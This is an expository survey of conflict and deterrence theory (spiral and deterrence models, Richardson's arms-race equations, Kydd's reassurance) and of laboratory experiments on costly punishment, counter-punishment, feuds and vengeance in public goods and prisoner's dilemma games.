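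Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model. Van Evera prefers to separate them because their remedies differ. In what he calls a tragedy, a state knows that its defences threaten others and will provoke them, but has no other way to be safe. Nobody misperceives anything, so better information would not help. He reserves "spiral model" for blunders, in which a mistake drives the conflict. A government that wrongly believes threats generally make others comply needs to learn how often states resist instead. Or a government may harm an interest that it did not know the other side had, as the United States did in 1950 when its troops approached China's border through Korea. That government needs to study how its own conduct looks to the other side.

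### Richardson's equations

None of this says how strong a reaction has to be before a quarrel runs away. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, worked this out for arms races in *Arms and Insecurity*, which appeared in 1960, after his death. Let x be one country's level of arms and y the other's. Their rates of change are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction coefficients k and l measure how fast each country arms in response to the other's weapons. The restraint coefficients a and b measure how strongly the cost of each country's own weapons holds it back. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

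The race settles down only if the product of the reaction coefficients (kl) is smaller than the product of the restraint coefficients (ab). If y stays fixed, x settles at (ky + g)/a, so each extra unit of y eventually adds k/a units to x. Each extra unit of x likewise adds l/b units to y. After a full round of reactions, one extra unit of arms therefore leads the same country to add another (k/a) × (l/b) units, and these additions shrink each round only if that number is below 1, which is the same as kl < ab. With a = b = 1, k = l = 0.8 and g = h = 10, both countries level off at 50, but if k and l are 1.2 instead, they arm without limit.

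The same arithmetic applies to an exchange of blows, such as one in which each side follows Axelrod's suggestion of returning nine-tenths of a tit for a tat. If each side returns 0.8 times the harm it just received, the total harm after a first blow of 10 approaches 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. If each side returns 1.2 times the harm, the first ten blows add up to about 260, and the total grows without limit.

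Whether a quarrel escalates without limit depends on how strongly both sides retaliate. Suppose A strikes a first blow of 10, B always returns 1.2 times the blow it receives, and A returns 0.8 times. Each round multiplies the blows by 0.96, so they shrink and eventually total 550. If A returned 0.7 times instead, the total would be about 138, and if A returned 0.9 times, the blows would grow forever. Someone who judged B by how its quarrels ended would reach a different verdict in each case, even though B retaliates just as harshly in all three.

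Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations cannot represent deterrence, because the coefficients k and l are positive, so more arms on one side always lead to more on the other. Economists and political scientists have since built models in which the players think but do not know what kind of opponent they face.

### Fear among parties who want peace

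Baliga and Sjöström, in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), show how a few real aggressors can make everyone arm. Two countries decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons, and each knows only its own cost. In a simple version with invented numbers, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 9. A country gains 1 if only it has new weapons and loses 10 if only the other country has them.

One country in nine has an arming cost below 1 and arms whatever its opponent does. The other eight in nine would prefer that nobody armed. But given a one-in-nine chance of facing an armed opponent, arming is worth 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 10 = 2, so countries with costs between 1 and 2 arm as well. That raises the chance of facing an armed opponent to two in nine and the value of arming to 3, so countries with costs up to 3 also arm. This continues until every country arms, which is the only stable outcome.

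Baliga and Sjöström prove that such a chain can make an arms race certain even when true aggressors are very rare, if the other countries' costs are spread in the right way. If nobody in the example had a cost between 1 and 2, the chain would stop at once. They also find that when aggressors are rare enough, talks beforehand can make an arms race very unlikely, even though talking costs nothing and neither side can check what the other says. Without talks, an observer in the example learns nothing from a purchase of weapons, because aggressors and frightened countries all buy them.

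*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) models how a greater power to retaliate affects peace. When both sides in the model have the same information, more weapons make peace easier to keep because war becomes a worse prospect. When each side has slightly different information and cannot be sure how the other will read the situation, a country may attack for fear that the other is about to. More weapons then make attacking a peaceful neighbour less attractive, but they can also make it more dangerous to let the other side strike first.

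The next table illustrates this, again with invented numbers. The second column gives what a country loses by attacking a neighbour that would have stayed peaceful. The third gives how much worse off the country is if the neighbour attacks while it waits than if both attack at the same time.

| Arsenals on both sides | Loss from attacking needlessly | Loss from waiting wrongly | Waiting pays if the chance of attack is below |
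|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Large | 8 | 0.5 | 94% |

Moving from small arsenals to medium ones doubles the loss from a needless attack, which is the quantity a deterrence theorist would look at. But peace becomes more fragile, because a surprise attack could now destroy most of a country's forces. With large arsenals, enough weapons survive a surprise attack to ruin the attacker, so striking early gains little. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find more generally that adding weapons can weaken peace at some arsenal sizes and strengthen it at others. The ability to retaliate after being attacked makes peace more stable, and weapons that have to be used early do not provide it.

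### Reassurance, and how cycles end

If fear is the problem, a peaceful country would like to prove that it is peaceful. Saying so is not enough, because an aggressor could say the same. Kydd, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), argues that the proof has to be a gesture that would require an aggressor to give up too much.

Suppose a peaceful country loses 1 point of security by withdrawing a tank division and gains 2 points from the cooperation it wins in return. An aggressor would gain 4 points from the other side's trust, because it plans to abuse it, but would lose 5 by withdrawing a division it needs for its attack. Only the peaceful country withdraws, so the withdrawal is good evidence of peaceful intentions. If the withdrawal were only a fifth of a division, the losses would be 0.2 and 1, so the aggressor would withdraw too and the other side would learn nothing about intentions.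 If the peaceful country had to withdraw three divisions, it would lose 3 points, so even it would refuse.

Kydd's main result is that trustworthy countries can often establish trust even when each begins by thinking the other is probably hostile. They do this through gestures large enough to deter imitation by an aggressor but small enough for a nervous government to risk. A country that has shown by retaliating that it will not accept exploitation can still make such a gesture to show that it does not want to exploit the other side. The result depends on an aggressor giving up more by making the gesture than a trustworthy country would, which is plausible for withdrawing tanks from a border but less so for an apology.

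*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) explains why some conflicts between groups might end even if nobody makes a conciliatory gesture. In the model, successive generations of two groups meet. Each group may be a bad type that always behaves aggressively, while a good group cooperates if it thinks the other will. Occasionally someone mistakes a friendly act for a hostile one. Each generation knows only a little about the past, in the simplest case just how the other side seemed to behave last time.

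Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the other group is bad and a 5 per cent chance, in each generation, of misreading a friendly act. If the first act looks hostile, the chance that the group is bad rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69 per cent, so it makes sense to respond with hostility. The other group sees this and does the same, and each hostile response prompts another.

Later generations inherit the conflict without knowing how it began. The longer the two groups have lived side by side, the more likely it is that somebody has made a mistake, so being in conflict becomes weaker evidence that the other group is bad. After eight generations the chance that it is bad has fallen to about 25 per cent, and after twenty to 15 per cent. Eventually a generation decides that the feud probably started by accident and tries cooperating. The attempt fails if the other group is bad, but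 if it is good, peace lasts until the next misreading.

This resembles the echo between two tit-for-tat players, except that here people can reason their way out of it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, forty years of mutual retaliation is weaker evidence of a vicious opponent than a single hostile act, because decent groups also get stuck in feuds. This conclusion depends on short memories. A group with a full record of who did what could look up who struck first and check whether the other side had ever passed up a chance for peace.

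### The deterrence theorists' reply

Deterrence theorists face an extreme form of tit for tat's problem, a threat that is not worth carrying out. The usual model of nuclear deterrence is a game called Chicken, in which war is the worst outcome for both sides, so a country that has already been attacked does better to give in than to retaliate. Bernard Brodie, an early nuclear strategist, proposed a solution in 1959: "the enemy must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us" (quoted in Zagare, 2023). This is Frank's argument about the angry briefcase owner applied to nuclear war. Zagare objects that it makes the theory inconsistent, because each country has to be rational when an opponent deters it and irrational when it deters an opponent.

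Schelling proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a country threatens only to raise the risk that events will get out of hand. Quackenbush (2010), in *Deterrence Theory*, accepts that this is logically consistent but doubts that anyone would believe such a threat. The standard example of a war by accident is the First World War, but he follows historians who think governments chose that war deliberately.

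Zagare and Kilgour's alternative, perfect deterrence theory, drops the assumption that everyone considers war the worst outcome. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* calls a threat credible only if the threatener would prefer conflict to giving way, a narrower sense than the one used so far. A threat is capable if the other side prefers the status quo to the conflict that would follow. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* describes a threat by Theodore Roosevelt that was not capable. Roosevelt warned the factions in a Cuban civil conflict that he would send troops if they raided American property. Both factions thought that American troops would help them, so both began harassing Americans.

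In the theory's simplest game, a challenger may demand something. The defender can concede or resist, and if it resists, the challenger can back down or hold firm. The players reason backwards from the last choice. In all four cases in the table, the defender likes the status quo best and the challenger most wants the defender to concede.

| Would the challenger rather fight than back down? | Would it rather fight than accept the status quo? | Would the defender rather fight than concede? | Outcome |
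|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Conflict |
| Yes | No | Yes | Status quo |
| Yes | No | No | Defender concedes |
| No | No | No | Status quo |

The defenders in the top two rows are equally willing to fight, but only one ends up in a conflict, because their challengers want different things. The defender in the bottom row would never fight, yet it also lives in peace, because its challenger would not fight either and knows that a demand would meet resistance. A defender's record of war and peace is therefore a poor guide to how ready it is to retaliate.

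In these cases each side knows what the other prefers. When they are unsure of this, Zagare finds that a peaceful outcome is nearly always possible but seldom the only one that rational players could reach. The theory then also predicts spirals. A challenger starts a crisis because it expects the defender to give in, but the defender responds. If the challenger infers that the defender will match any further step, it stops and the conflict stays limited. If it infers that one more step will make the defender give in, it escalates, and if it is wrong the result is all-out war. Overconfidence drives this escalation, whereas the spiral model attributes it to fear.

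Perfect deterrence theory nevertheless recommends less force than its name suggests. A punishment has to be severe enough to hurt, but past a certain point extra severity does not make deterrence more likely to succeed, and it can make carrying out the threat so harmful to the threatener that it would rather concede. Zagare therefore favours small arsenals and bargaining that rewards cooperation and responds to defection, and he expects an unconditionally hard line to fail. This form of deterrence is much closer to tit for tat than to Brodie's vindictive state. Zagare claims considerable empirical support for it, which has to be checked against how states have behaved.

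### What decides between the models

Much of the disagreement is over whether toughness by one side makes the other side tougher or softer. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström represent these two possibilities as different games. The games differ in each side's preferences, which outsiders cannot observe. A country in a Stag Hunt likes mutual cooperation best but would rather fight than yield, so it becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression, as the spiral model assumes. A country in Chicken would most like the other side to yield but would rather yield itself than fight, so it gives way when it expects aggression, as the deterrence model assumes.

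The MIT handout advises more firmness when the other side's demands are illegitimate, when it is strong enough to think its threats won the concession, and when conceding would give it resources to press its next demand. But the handout adds that some aggressors do not know they are aggressors. A state that has forgotten its past attacks, or that sincerely believes in a bad claim, will see firmness as an unprovoked insult, so appeasing it may be safer.

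In the formal models, fear matters more when a surprise attack would be decisive, when each side knows little about the other, and when neither can make a gesture that an aggressor would not copy. When each side can absorb an attack and then respond, it has less reason to strike first, and a threat to retaliate is more likely to deter.

When governments cannot determine an opponent's intentions, they rely on temperament. Tang argues in *Fear in International Politics* that there are only two basic positions on how to cope with fear of others' unknown intentions, and that neither follows from the other assumptions of the theories that adopt them. Jervis mentions that after the Second World War the United States even asked Stalin what he intended. He notes that reading an opponent's private telegrams would be better, but an opponent who knew about it could plant false ones.

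He advises choosing a policy that will not fail disastrously if the guess about the opponent is wrong. Suppose that a country that conciliates loses 10 points against an aggressor and nothing against a frightened opponent, while a country that stands firm loses 2 against an aggressor and 6 against a frightened opponent. With only these two choices, firmness is better when the chance of facing an aggressor is above 43 per cent, so the decision depends entirely on that estimate. Suppose a third policy combines firmness with reassurance and loses 3 points against an aggressor and 1 against a frightened opponent. It is the best choice whenever the chance of facing an aggressor is between 12.5 and 83 per cent, so people who disagree sharply about the opponent can still agree on what to do.

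Policies with costs like these are hard to find. In 1953 American intelligence analysts considered how to press China and the Soviet Union into an armistice in Korea. The analysts thought both countries would probably agree if, before any attack, they faced a clear choice between an armistice and severe losses. But the analysts doubted that the United States could make the choice clear without attacking, and an attack would put Communist prestige at stake and make it harder to back down.

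## Laboratory experiments on punishment and counter-punishment

Economists and psychologists can stage small conflicts in a laboratory, with students and small sums of money, and compare what happens with and without a threat. The analysts of 1953 could not do this with the Korean crisis. Many experiments use a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for groups. In the usual version, each of four players receives 20 units of money per round and decides how many to put into a common pot. Each unit in the pot pays 0.4 units to every player, whether or not that player contributed. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the contributors get 24 each and the free rider gets 44.

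To study punishment, experimenters add a second stage in which players see what each of the others contributed and can pay to reduce someone's earnings, usually 1 unit for every 3 the target loses. A selfish player with nothing to gain from later rounds would never pay.

### The case for punishment

Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, had 240 students play six rounds with the punishment stage and six without it. They reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two players met twice, so any improvement a punisher paid for would benefit only strangers. Most students still punished at least once, and they mainly punished people who had contributed less than they had. Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it.

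The opportunity to punish can greatly increase contributions. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) reports results from an earlier experiment by Fehr and Gächter. In groups whose members changed, players contributed an average of 3.7 units when they could not punish and 11.5 when they could. In groups that stayed together, the average rose from 7.5 to 17, and 89 per cent of the people who were punished contributed more afterwards.

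Higher contributions do not necessarily make a group richer, because punishing destroys money. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth nothing. The free rider is 12 units better off than if he had contributed. The others have to spend 4 units between them to wipe out this gain, which leaves the group 16 units poorer that round. If the free rider then contributes everything, the group earns 12 units more per round and recovers the loss within two rounds. If the group breaks up straight away, the punishers do not benefit from his later contributions. Average income in the 2002 experiment was usually lower in the rounds with punishment.

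Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, kept the same people together for 50 rounds. Groups that could punish contributed more than groups that could not, and earned about 3 units more per person per round over the whole game. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, got a similar result in Melbourne with groups that played for 30 rounds. In the first five rounds, groups that could punish earned 2.9 units per person less than groups that could not, although this gap could be chance. In the last five, they earned 5.9 more. Punishment fell by about 70 per cent between the first half of the game and the second, while contributions stayed high.

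This is close to what a deterrence theorist would hope to see. The threat of punishment remains, people carry it out less and less, and cooperation does not decline. But players in this version had only one chance to punish per round and received new identification numbers each round, so they could not find out who had punished them and take revenge.

### When punishment takes up a turn

In these games, people punish in a separate stage, where their only other choice is to do nothing. In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues made punishment a third move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who punished could not cooperate or defect in that round. They recruited 104 students from the Boston area, who played in pairs and changed partners after each game. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, which gives an average of four rounds per game.

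A player who cooperated lost 1 point, and the partner gained 2 points in one version of the game and 3 in the other. A player who defected took 1 point from the partner. A player who punished lost 1 point and made the partner lose 4. Other students played the same games without the option to punish.

| Partner's gain from cooperation | Cooperative moves, no punishment option | Cooperative moves, with the option | Punishing moves |
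|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 points | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

With the option to punish, cooperation more than doubled in the first version, but average earnings did not change significantly in either version. The payoffs explain why. In the first version, cooperating created 1 point overall, defecting only moved a point from one player to the other, and punishing destroyed 5. The average move created 0.21 points without the option to punish and 0.14 with it (0.52 from cooperation minus 0.38 lost to punishment). In the second version, where cooperating created 2 points, the average move created 0.86 points without the option and 0.90 with it.

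Players who punished more earned less. In the first version, the five highest earners never punished. They might have been lucky in their partners, so Dreber and colleagues looked at what people did immediately after a partner's defection. High earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish. Punishing a defection typically failed to restore cooperation, and sometimes the partner punished back.

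Dreber and colleagues conclude that costly punishment is maladaptive in games of cooperation, and suggest that it evolved for other purposes, such as forcing weaker individuals to submit. I think this goes further than the data — 

nobody told some players to punish and others not to, so a person who punished may have played badly in other ways too. The winners also played among people who might punish them or anyone else. They may have profited from the extra cooperation that this threat produced while the losers paid for it, and a comparison of players within one session cannot rule that out.

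Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, objects that the result follows from studying pairs. Two people can already sustain cooperation with tit for tat, so paying to hurt the partner adds nothing. In a larger group, defecting in response to a free rider also hurts the cooperators, and only punishment can single out the free rider. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), which also used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, supports the first half of this objection. Defectors were most likely to switch to cooperation if their partner had cooperated. Adding punishment did not help, and in some circumstances it made the punished partner more likely to defect and retaliate.

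### Whether withdrawing cooperation is retaliation

The winners in Boston did not punish, but they did retaliate if retaliation includes withdrawing cooperation. Their defections also did some direct harm. In the second version, defecting instead of cooperating left the partner 4 points worse off, because it withheld 3 points and took 1. Punishing instead of cooperating left the partner 7 points worse off. Since a player gained 1 point by defecting and lost 1 by punishing, the losers gave up 2 extra points to do 3 points of extra harm, a much worse ratio than the nominal 4 points of harm for 1.

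There is good reason to count withdrawing cooperation as retaliation when studying deterrence. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) reviews repeated prisoner's dilemmas and finds that people are more likely to open with cooperation when the game is more likely to continue. When players can only cooperate or defect, a defector's main risk from a longer game is that the partner will stop cooperating.

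Withdrawing cooperation is weaker evidence of character, because cooperating with a steady defector loses money and even a player with no interest in deterring or hurting anyone would stop. It is stronger evidence when stopping lowers the player's own earnings. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with an extortioner, a strategy that secures an excessive share of the gains from cooperation. The human players would have earned more by cooperating fully, but they refused, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the extortioner's by more. Self-protection cannot explain this refusal, which looks much more like costly punishment than like the winners' defections in Boston.

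### Punishing the punisher

Nikiforakis added a third stage to the public goods game, in which players who had been punished could pay to punish their punishers. He ran the experiment at Royal Holloway, University of London, with 84 students, including the control groups. Each game lasted ten rounds, played either in fixed groups of four or in groups that changed every round.

By the last round, players who faced counter-punishment contributed only about 3 of their 20 units, whether their groups were fixed or changing. In the control groups, where punished players could not retaliate, players contributed 12.5 units in fixed groups and 9.3 in changing ones. The controls exaggerate the difference, since each had only 12 students, who contributed more than the others even without punishment. Still, contributions fell over time in the groups with counter-punishment, and in most rounds these groups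 earned less than they had when nobody could punish. The published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), also reports that cooperation broke down and earnings were lower.

Players retaliated against only 30 per cent of punishments in fixed groups and 25 per cent in changing ones. When players in fixed groups retaliated, they returned the same number of points in 44 per cent of cases and more in 41 per cent, so the reaction coefficient was usually 1 or higher. The possibility of revenge had a larger effect by discouraging punishment. Players punished less often than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, even though there was more free riding to punish. Free riders also took punishment less seriously, and only 30 per cent of people punished in fixed groups went on to contribute more. One student spent 77 points punishing the rest of his group, failed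 to change their behaviour and eventually lowered his own contributions.

So retaliation in this experiment deterred people from enforcing cooperation. A reputation for hitting back helps protect a free rider for the same reason it helps protect Schelling's insurance company.

Because the experiment always ended after the third stage, a player who took revenge in that stage risked no retaliation. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, Counterpunishment and Sanction Enforcement in a Social Dilemma Experiment*, let players punish each other over several stages and varied what they could respond to. Contributions fell when players could avenge punishments and rose, by a smaller amount, when they could punish others for failing to punish. With five stages of unrestricted punishment, players ended up worse off than in a game without punishment.

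### Feuds, and people who avoid them

People who foresee a feud may try to prevent it. *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2011) reports an experiment in which each stage of punishment was followed by another for as long as somebody kept punishing and could pay for it. Participants recognised the danger of a feud and adopted strategies that prevented one. Only about 7 per cent of groups went through enough stages for a feud to be possible.

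In *I Dare You to Punish Me*, Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012) gave 96 students five stages of punishment after each public goods round. They counted a vendetta whenever A punished B, B punished A, and A punished B again. There were 71 vendettas, about one per group per round of the public goods game, against 0.03 in the earlier experiment. Almost half ended only because the stages ran out. Students who took part in a vendetta left with an average of 10.44 euros, compared with 17.05 for those who never did.

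Fehl and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. In the 2011 experiment, an angry player could spend everything he had on a single punishment, so starting a feud was very risky. In their own experiment, a single punishment cost the target at most 3 euros out of a starting balance of 20. If they are right, the prospect of severe revenge in the 2011 experiment deterred players from starting feuds, but it also let some free riders go unpunished. That would fit the models in which a large capacity to retaliate prevents war, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

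A vendetta followed in 23 per cent of cases when a contributor punished a non-contributor, and in about half of cases after any other first punishment, such as one contributor punishing another. People were more willing to accept a punishment they had visibly earned. Contributors also gained something from punishing, because the share of students who contributed rose from 48 to 72 per cent over three rounds, despite the vendettas.

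In the second and third rounds, once the students could guess how many stages there would be, ten of the 96 spent heavily on punishment in the final stage, when nobody could respond. This was partly delayed revenge for earlier punishments. Some of these students would have seemed forgiving to anyone who saw only the first four stages.

Fehl and colleagues also ran a version in pairs, with 42 students, and found only 12 vendettas in 105 games. That agrees with Roberts's view that costly punishment is suited to groups. But the pairs had less reason to punish, since nearly 80 per cent of them cooperated from the start, and they could punish only by one fixed amount.

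Engelmann and Nikiforakis included a treatment to test whether long horizons still help when players can take revenge. Players in this treatment had permanent identification numbers, full information about who had punished whom, and as many stages as they wanted. The table shows averages per person per round, with ten groups in each row.

| Treatment | Contributions, rounds 1–15 | Contributions, rounds 16–30 | Punishment points, rounds 1–15 | Punishment points, rounds 16–30 | Earnings, rounds 1–15 | Earnings, rounds 16–30 |
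|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.9 | 4.5 | none | none | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| One anonymous chance to punish | 12.3 | 14.8 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Open-ended punishment, known identities | 12.7 | 12.5 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

Players contributed about as much when revenge was possible as when it was not, but they never stopped punishing, and their earnings in the second half were not significantly higher than without punishment. Engelmann and Nikiforakis trace most of the persistent punishment to feuds in two of the ten groups. In one group, everybody was contributing the full 20 units by round 18, but then one member contributed only 9.

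Two of the ten groups had a long feud, although all ten had the same rules, so the averages describe hardly any group well. The experiment also cannot establish that revenge destroyed the long-run gain, because the difference in earnings between the two punishment treatments could be due to chance.

What players know about each other may matter more for cooperation than whether they can retaliate. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (2016), Andrighetto et al. gave members of fixed groups permanent identifiers, so players could follow each other's conduct over time. Nikiforakis had changed the identifiers every round, so players could not build a reputation for punishing fairly. Andrighetto et al. found no less cooperation than earlier studies had found in games without counter-punishment. Contributions and earnings were higher whenever players could talk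 to each other.

### Punishing people who cooperate

In all these games, some people pay to punish those who contribute the most. This is usually called antisocial punishment (Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*). How common it is depends heavily on where the players live. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same ten-round public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Players in Boston and Copenhagen aimed nearly all their punishment at people who had contributed less than they had, while players in Athens and Muscat punished high contributors almost as much as free riders.

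Groups that could punish cooperated much less in places where antisocial punishment was common. Average contributions when punishment was available ranged from 5.7 units in Athens to 18 in Boston. Antisocial punishment was more frequent in societies with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law, though a sample of 16 cities can show only a rough correlation.

Some punishment of cooperators is probably revenge. Free riders who are punished may guess that a high contributor was responsible, and earlier work discussed in *Punishment as a Means of Competition* found that people punish cooperators more after receiving more punishment. When players cannot see who punished them, they have to guess, so their revenge also falls on players who did not punish them.

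Punishing contributors weakens deterrence, according to Myerson's measure of what a threat is worth. If a group punishes contributors and free riders equally often, a player in it has no reason to contribute, however much punishment there is.

### Mistakes and misjudged blows

The players in these experiments always knew what the others had done. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, added noise to a repeated prisoner's dilemma without costly punishment. In the noisiest version, the computer reversed each move with a probability of one in eight. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. After each round, there was a seven-in-eight chance of another.

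Over eight rounds, a partner who always means to cooperate has about a two in three chance of defecting at least once. The chance that such a partner defects in both of two given consecutive rounds is only 1 in 64, so a second defection in a row is much stronger evidence about intentions than the first. In the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, successful players were accordingly lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate after a single defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning that they tried to return to cooperation after retaliating.

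Leniency did badly in Axelrod's second tournament, where TESTER exploited tit for two tats. But those games had no noise, and some programs were written to test how much they could defect without provoking retaliation.

People can also misjudge how much force they are using. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill and colleagues (2003) tested volunteers in pairs. A device pressed on one person's finger, and that person then pressed on the other's. The two took turns, each instructed to use exactly the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by nearly 40 per cent at each turn. At that rate, it would increase more than tenfold in eight turns.

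The volunteers were trying to be fair. In a further test, people pressed too hard when they reproduced a force with a finger, but they were accurate when they used a joystick to control a machine that did the pressing. The brain apparently reduces the sensations it expects from the body's own movements, so people feel their own blows as weaker than equally hard blows they receive. Both partners in such an exchange can therefore honestly believe that the other escalated it.

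The experiment is about touch, so the 40 per cent figure can't readily be applied to tariffs or air strikes. But it shows that a reaction coefficient above 1 need not come from anger. Players in a public goods game can't make this error, because both see the same number of points on their screens. That may help explain why so many of Nikiforakis's students returned exactly what they had received.

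### Deterrence outside the laboratory

These experiments are valuable because the experimenter decides who can punish, which gives a cleaner comparison than historians almost ever get. When contributions rise once punishment is allowed, and stay high as punishment becomes rare, deterrence is the natural explanation. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory, but he doubts that the experiments show that it does so in ordinary life.

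The players' anonymity is one reason to be cautious about generalizing from these experiments. A player whose identifier changes every round cannot build a reputation for fair enforcement or for revenge, which removes most of Schelling's and Frank's reasons for carrying out a threat that also harms the person who made it. Anonymity also protects punishers from retaliation by the friends and relatives of the people they punish. Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that groups in daily life often leave punishment to a police force or a head of department because open-ended punishment between equals works badly.

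The players are also equals, whereas Nikiforakis suspects that free riders outside the laboratory are often stronger than the people they exploit, which would make punishing them still more dangerous. Nor does the damage last, because players usually get a fresh 20 units each round. A family that has lost its house in a feud, or a country that has lost its army, enters the next conflict worse off. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) note that until recently there were surprisingly few experiments on social dilemmas in which earlier play changes what is possible later.

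These experiments also reveal little about whether the same people would be quarrelsome elsewhere, because most of the experimenters compared groups under different rules and did not follow individuals from one kind of dispute to another. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, however, compares people by how they behave when nobody can punish them. Those who free rode under that condition punished low contributors about as much as those who cooperated as long as others did.

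## Laboratory experiments on why people retaliate and what onlookers infer

A free rider who punishes other free riders may want them to contribute more, or may simply want to hurt them. The usual public goods game cannot separate these motives, because a punished player both loses money and learns that somebody objected. Even when no two players meet twice, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, a punisher may hope that the target will treat other people better after leaving the laboratory. Brain scans do not separate the motives either, because the reward regions that are active when people punish wrongdoers also respond to benefits that people expect much later.

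### Punishment that its target never learns about

In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) designed an experiment in which punishment could harm its target without teaching a lesson. In Zurich, 111 young men each played the punisher in a game with two strangers, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander each had 5 Swiss francs to entrust to the trustee, and the experimenters multiplied this money by a number between 2 and 6. The trustee then returned 0, 25 or 50 per cent to one of the two, while a computer decided what the other got back. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to take twice as much from the trustee.

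When punishment was open, the trustee got a letter saying whether the punisher had reduced his pay and by how much. When it was hidden, he got no such letter and could not work out from his payment whether he had been punished, because he did not know how much money he had held or how much the computer had returned. The punishers had to pass a quiz to show that they understood this.

Hidden punishment cannot deter anyone, but its motive isn't necessarily revenge, because the punisher might just dislike earning less than the trustee. In some games, the computer therefore made both decisions, so that the trustee was not to blame for what he kept. The table shows, for each motive, when a punisher should spend more on punishment after getting nothing back than after getting a fair share.

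| Punisher's motive | Trustee decides, open punishment | Trustee decides, hidden punishment | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring future offences | Yes | No | No |
| Making the wrongdoer suffer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evening out the pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each man played 54 games with different strangers and received the money from one game. When a trustee returned nothing, the men punished more often and spent more on it, even if the trustee would never find out. The effect of the trustee's choice on their spending, measured by Cohen's d, was 0.99 with open punishment and 0.74 with hidden punishment, where 0.8 usually counts as large. They also spent more on hidden punishment when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had. That difference fits vengefulness, and it can't be explained by a dislike of inequality or by general spite, which would fall on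 blameless trustees too.

The men spent still more when the trustee would find out, which suggests that many also wanted to teach him something. But Crockett and colleagues concede that some may have wanted the letter to hurt his feelings, so the extra spending does not isolate the desire to deter.

Some of the hidden punishment could also be habit, like tit for tat retaliating in the last round. But habit alone would not make people spend less when punishment is hidden, so these men gave some thought to what their punishment could achieve.

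When the trustee cheated the bystander instead, the men punished less often and spent less. The extra amount they spent on open punishment did not differ measurably between the two cases. But they spent more on hidden punishment of a deliberate cheat when they were the victims. Being a victim seems to strengthen the wish to hurt the offender more than the wish to correct him.

The men's own reports of their motives gave a different picture. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence 3.06 on average as a reason for punishing, and retribution 1.75. Those who rated deterrence higher increased their spending more when the trustee would find out, but ratings of retribution did not predict how the men punished.

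These individuals acted alone, and groups may respond more to consequences. In *Third-Party Punishment* (2014), groups watched a single round of a prisoner's dilemma and could punish the players. They punished more when the penalty could deter than when it could only be retributive.

### Desert and deterrence in sentencing

Another way to find out why people punish is to see what makes them punish more heavily. Suppose an employer catches one theft in ten, and each theft brings the thief 100 dollars. To make stealing unprofitable, the employer has to impose a fine of at least 1,000 dollars for each theft it catches. If it caught every theft, a fine of 100 dollars would be enough. Under the theory of just deserts, by contrast, the punishment should fit the wrong, so the chance of catching the thief makes no difference.

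Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, asked 336 Princeton students to sentence an offender in a short story. They varied how much punishment the offender deserved. In some stories he embezzled money, and in others he illegally dumped toxic waste. In one version he embezzled either to help his company's underpaid foreign workers or to pay for gambling and a lavish life. They also varied what deterrence required, by making the crime easy or hard to detect or by changing how much publicity the sentence would get. The students rated how severe the punishment should be on a scale from 1 to 7:

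| | Less deserving of punishment | More deserving of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Less need for deterrence | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| More need for deterrence | 4.17 | 5.46 |

Desert raised the rating by about 1.3 points, from several months in prison to slightly more than a year. The need for deterrence raised it by about 0.1 points, which could be chance. The whole effect of desert was accounted for by how serious and outrageous the students thought the crime was.

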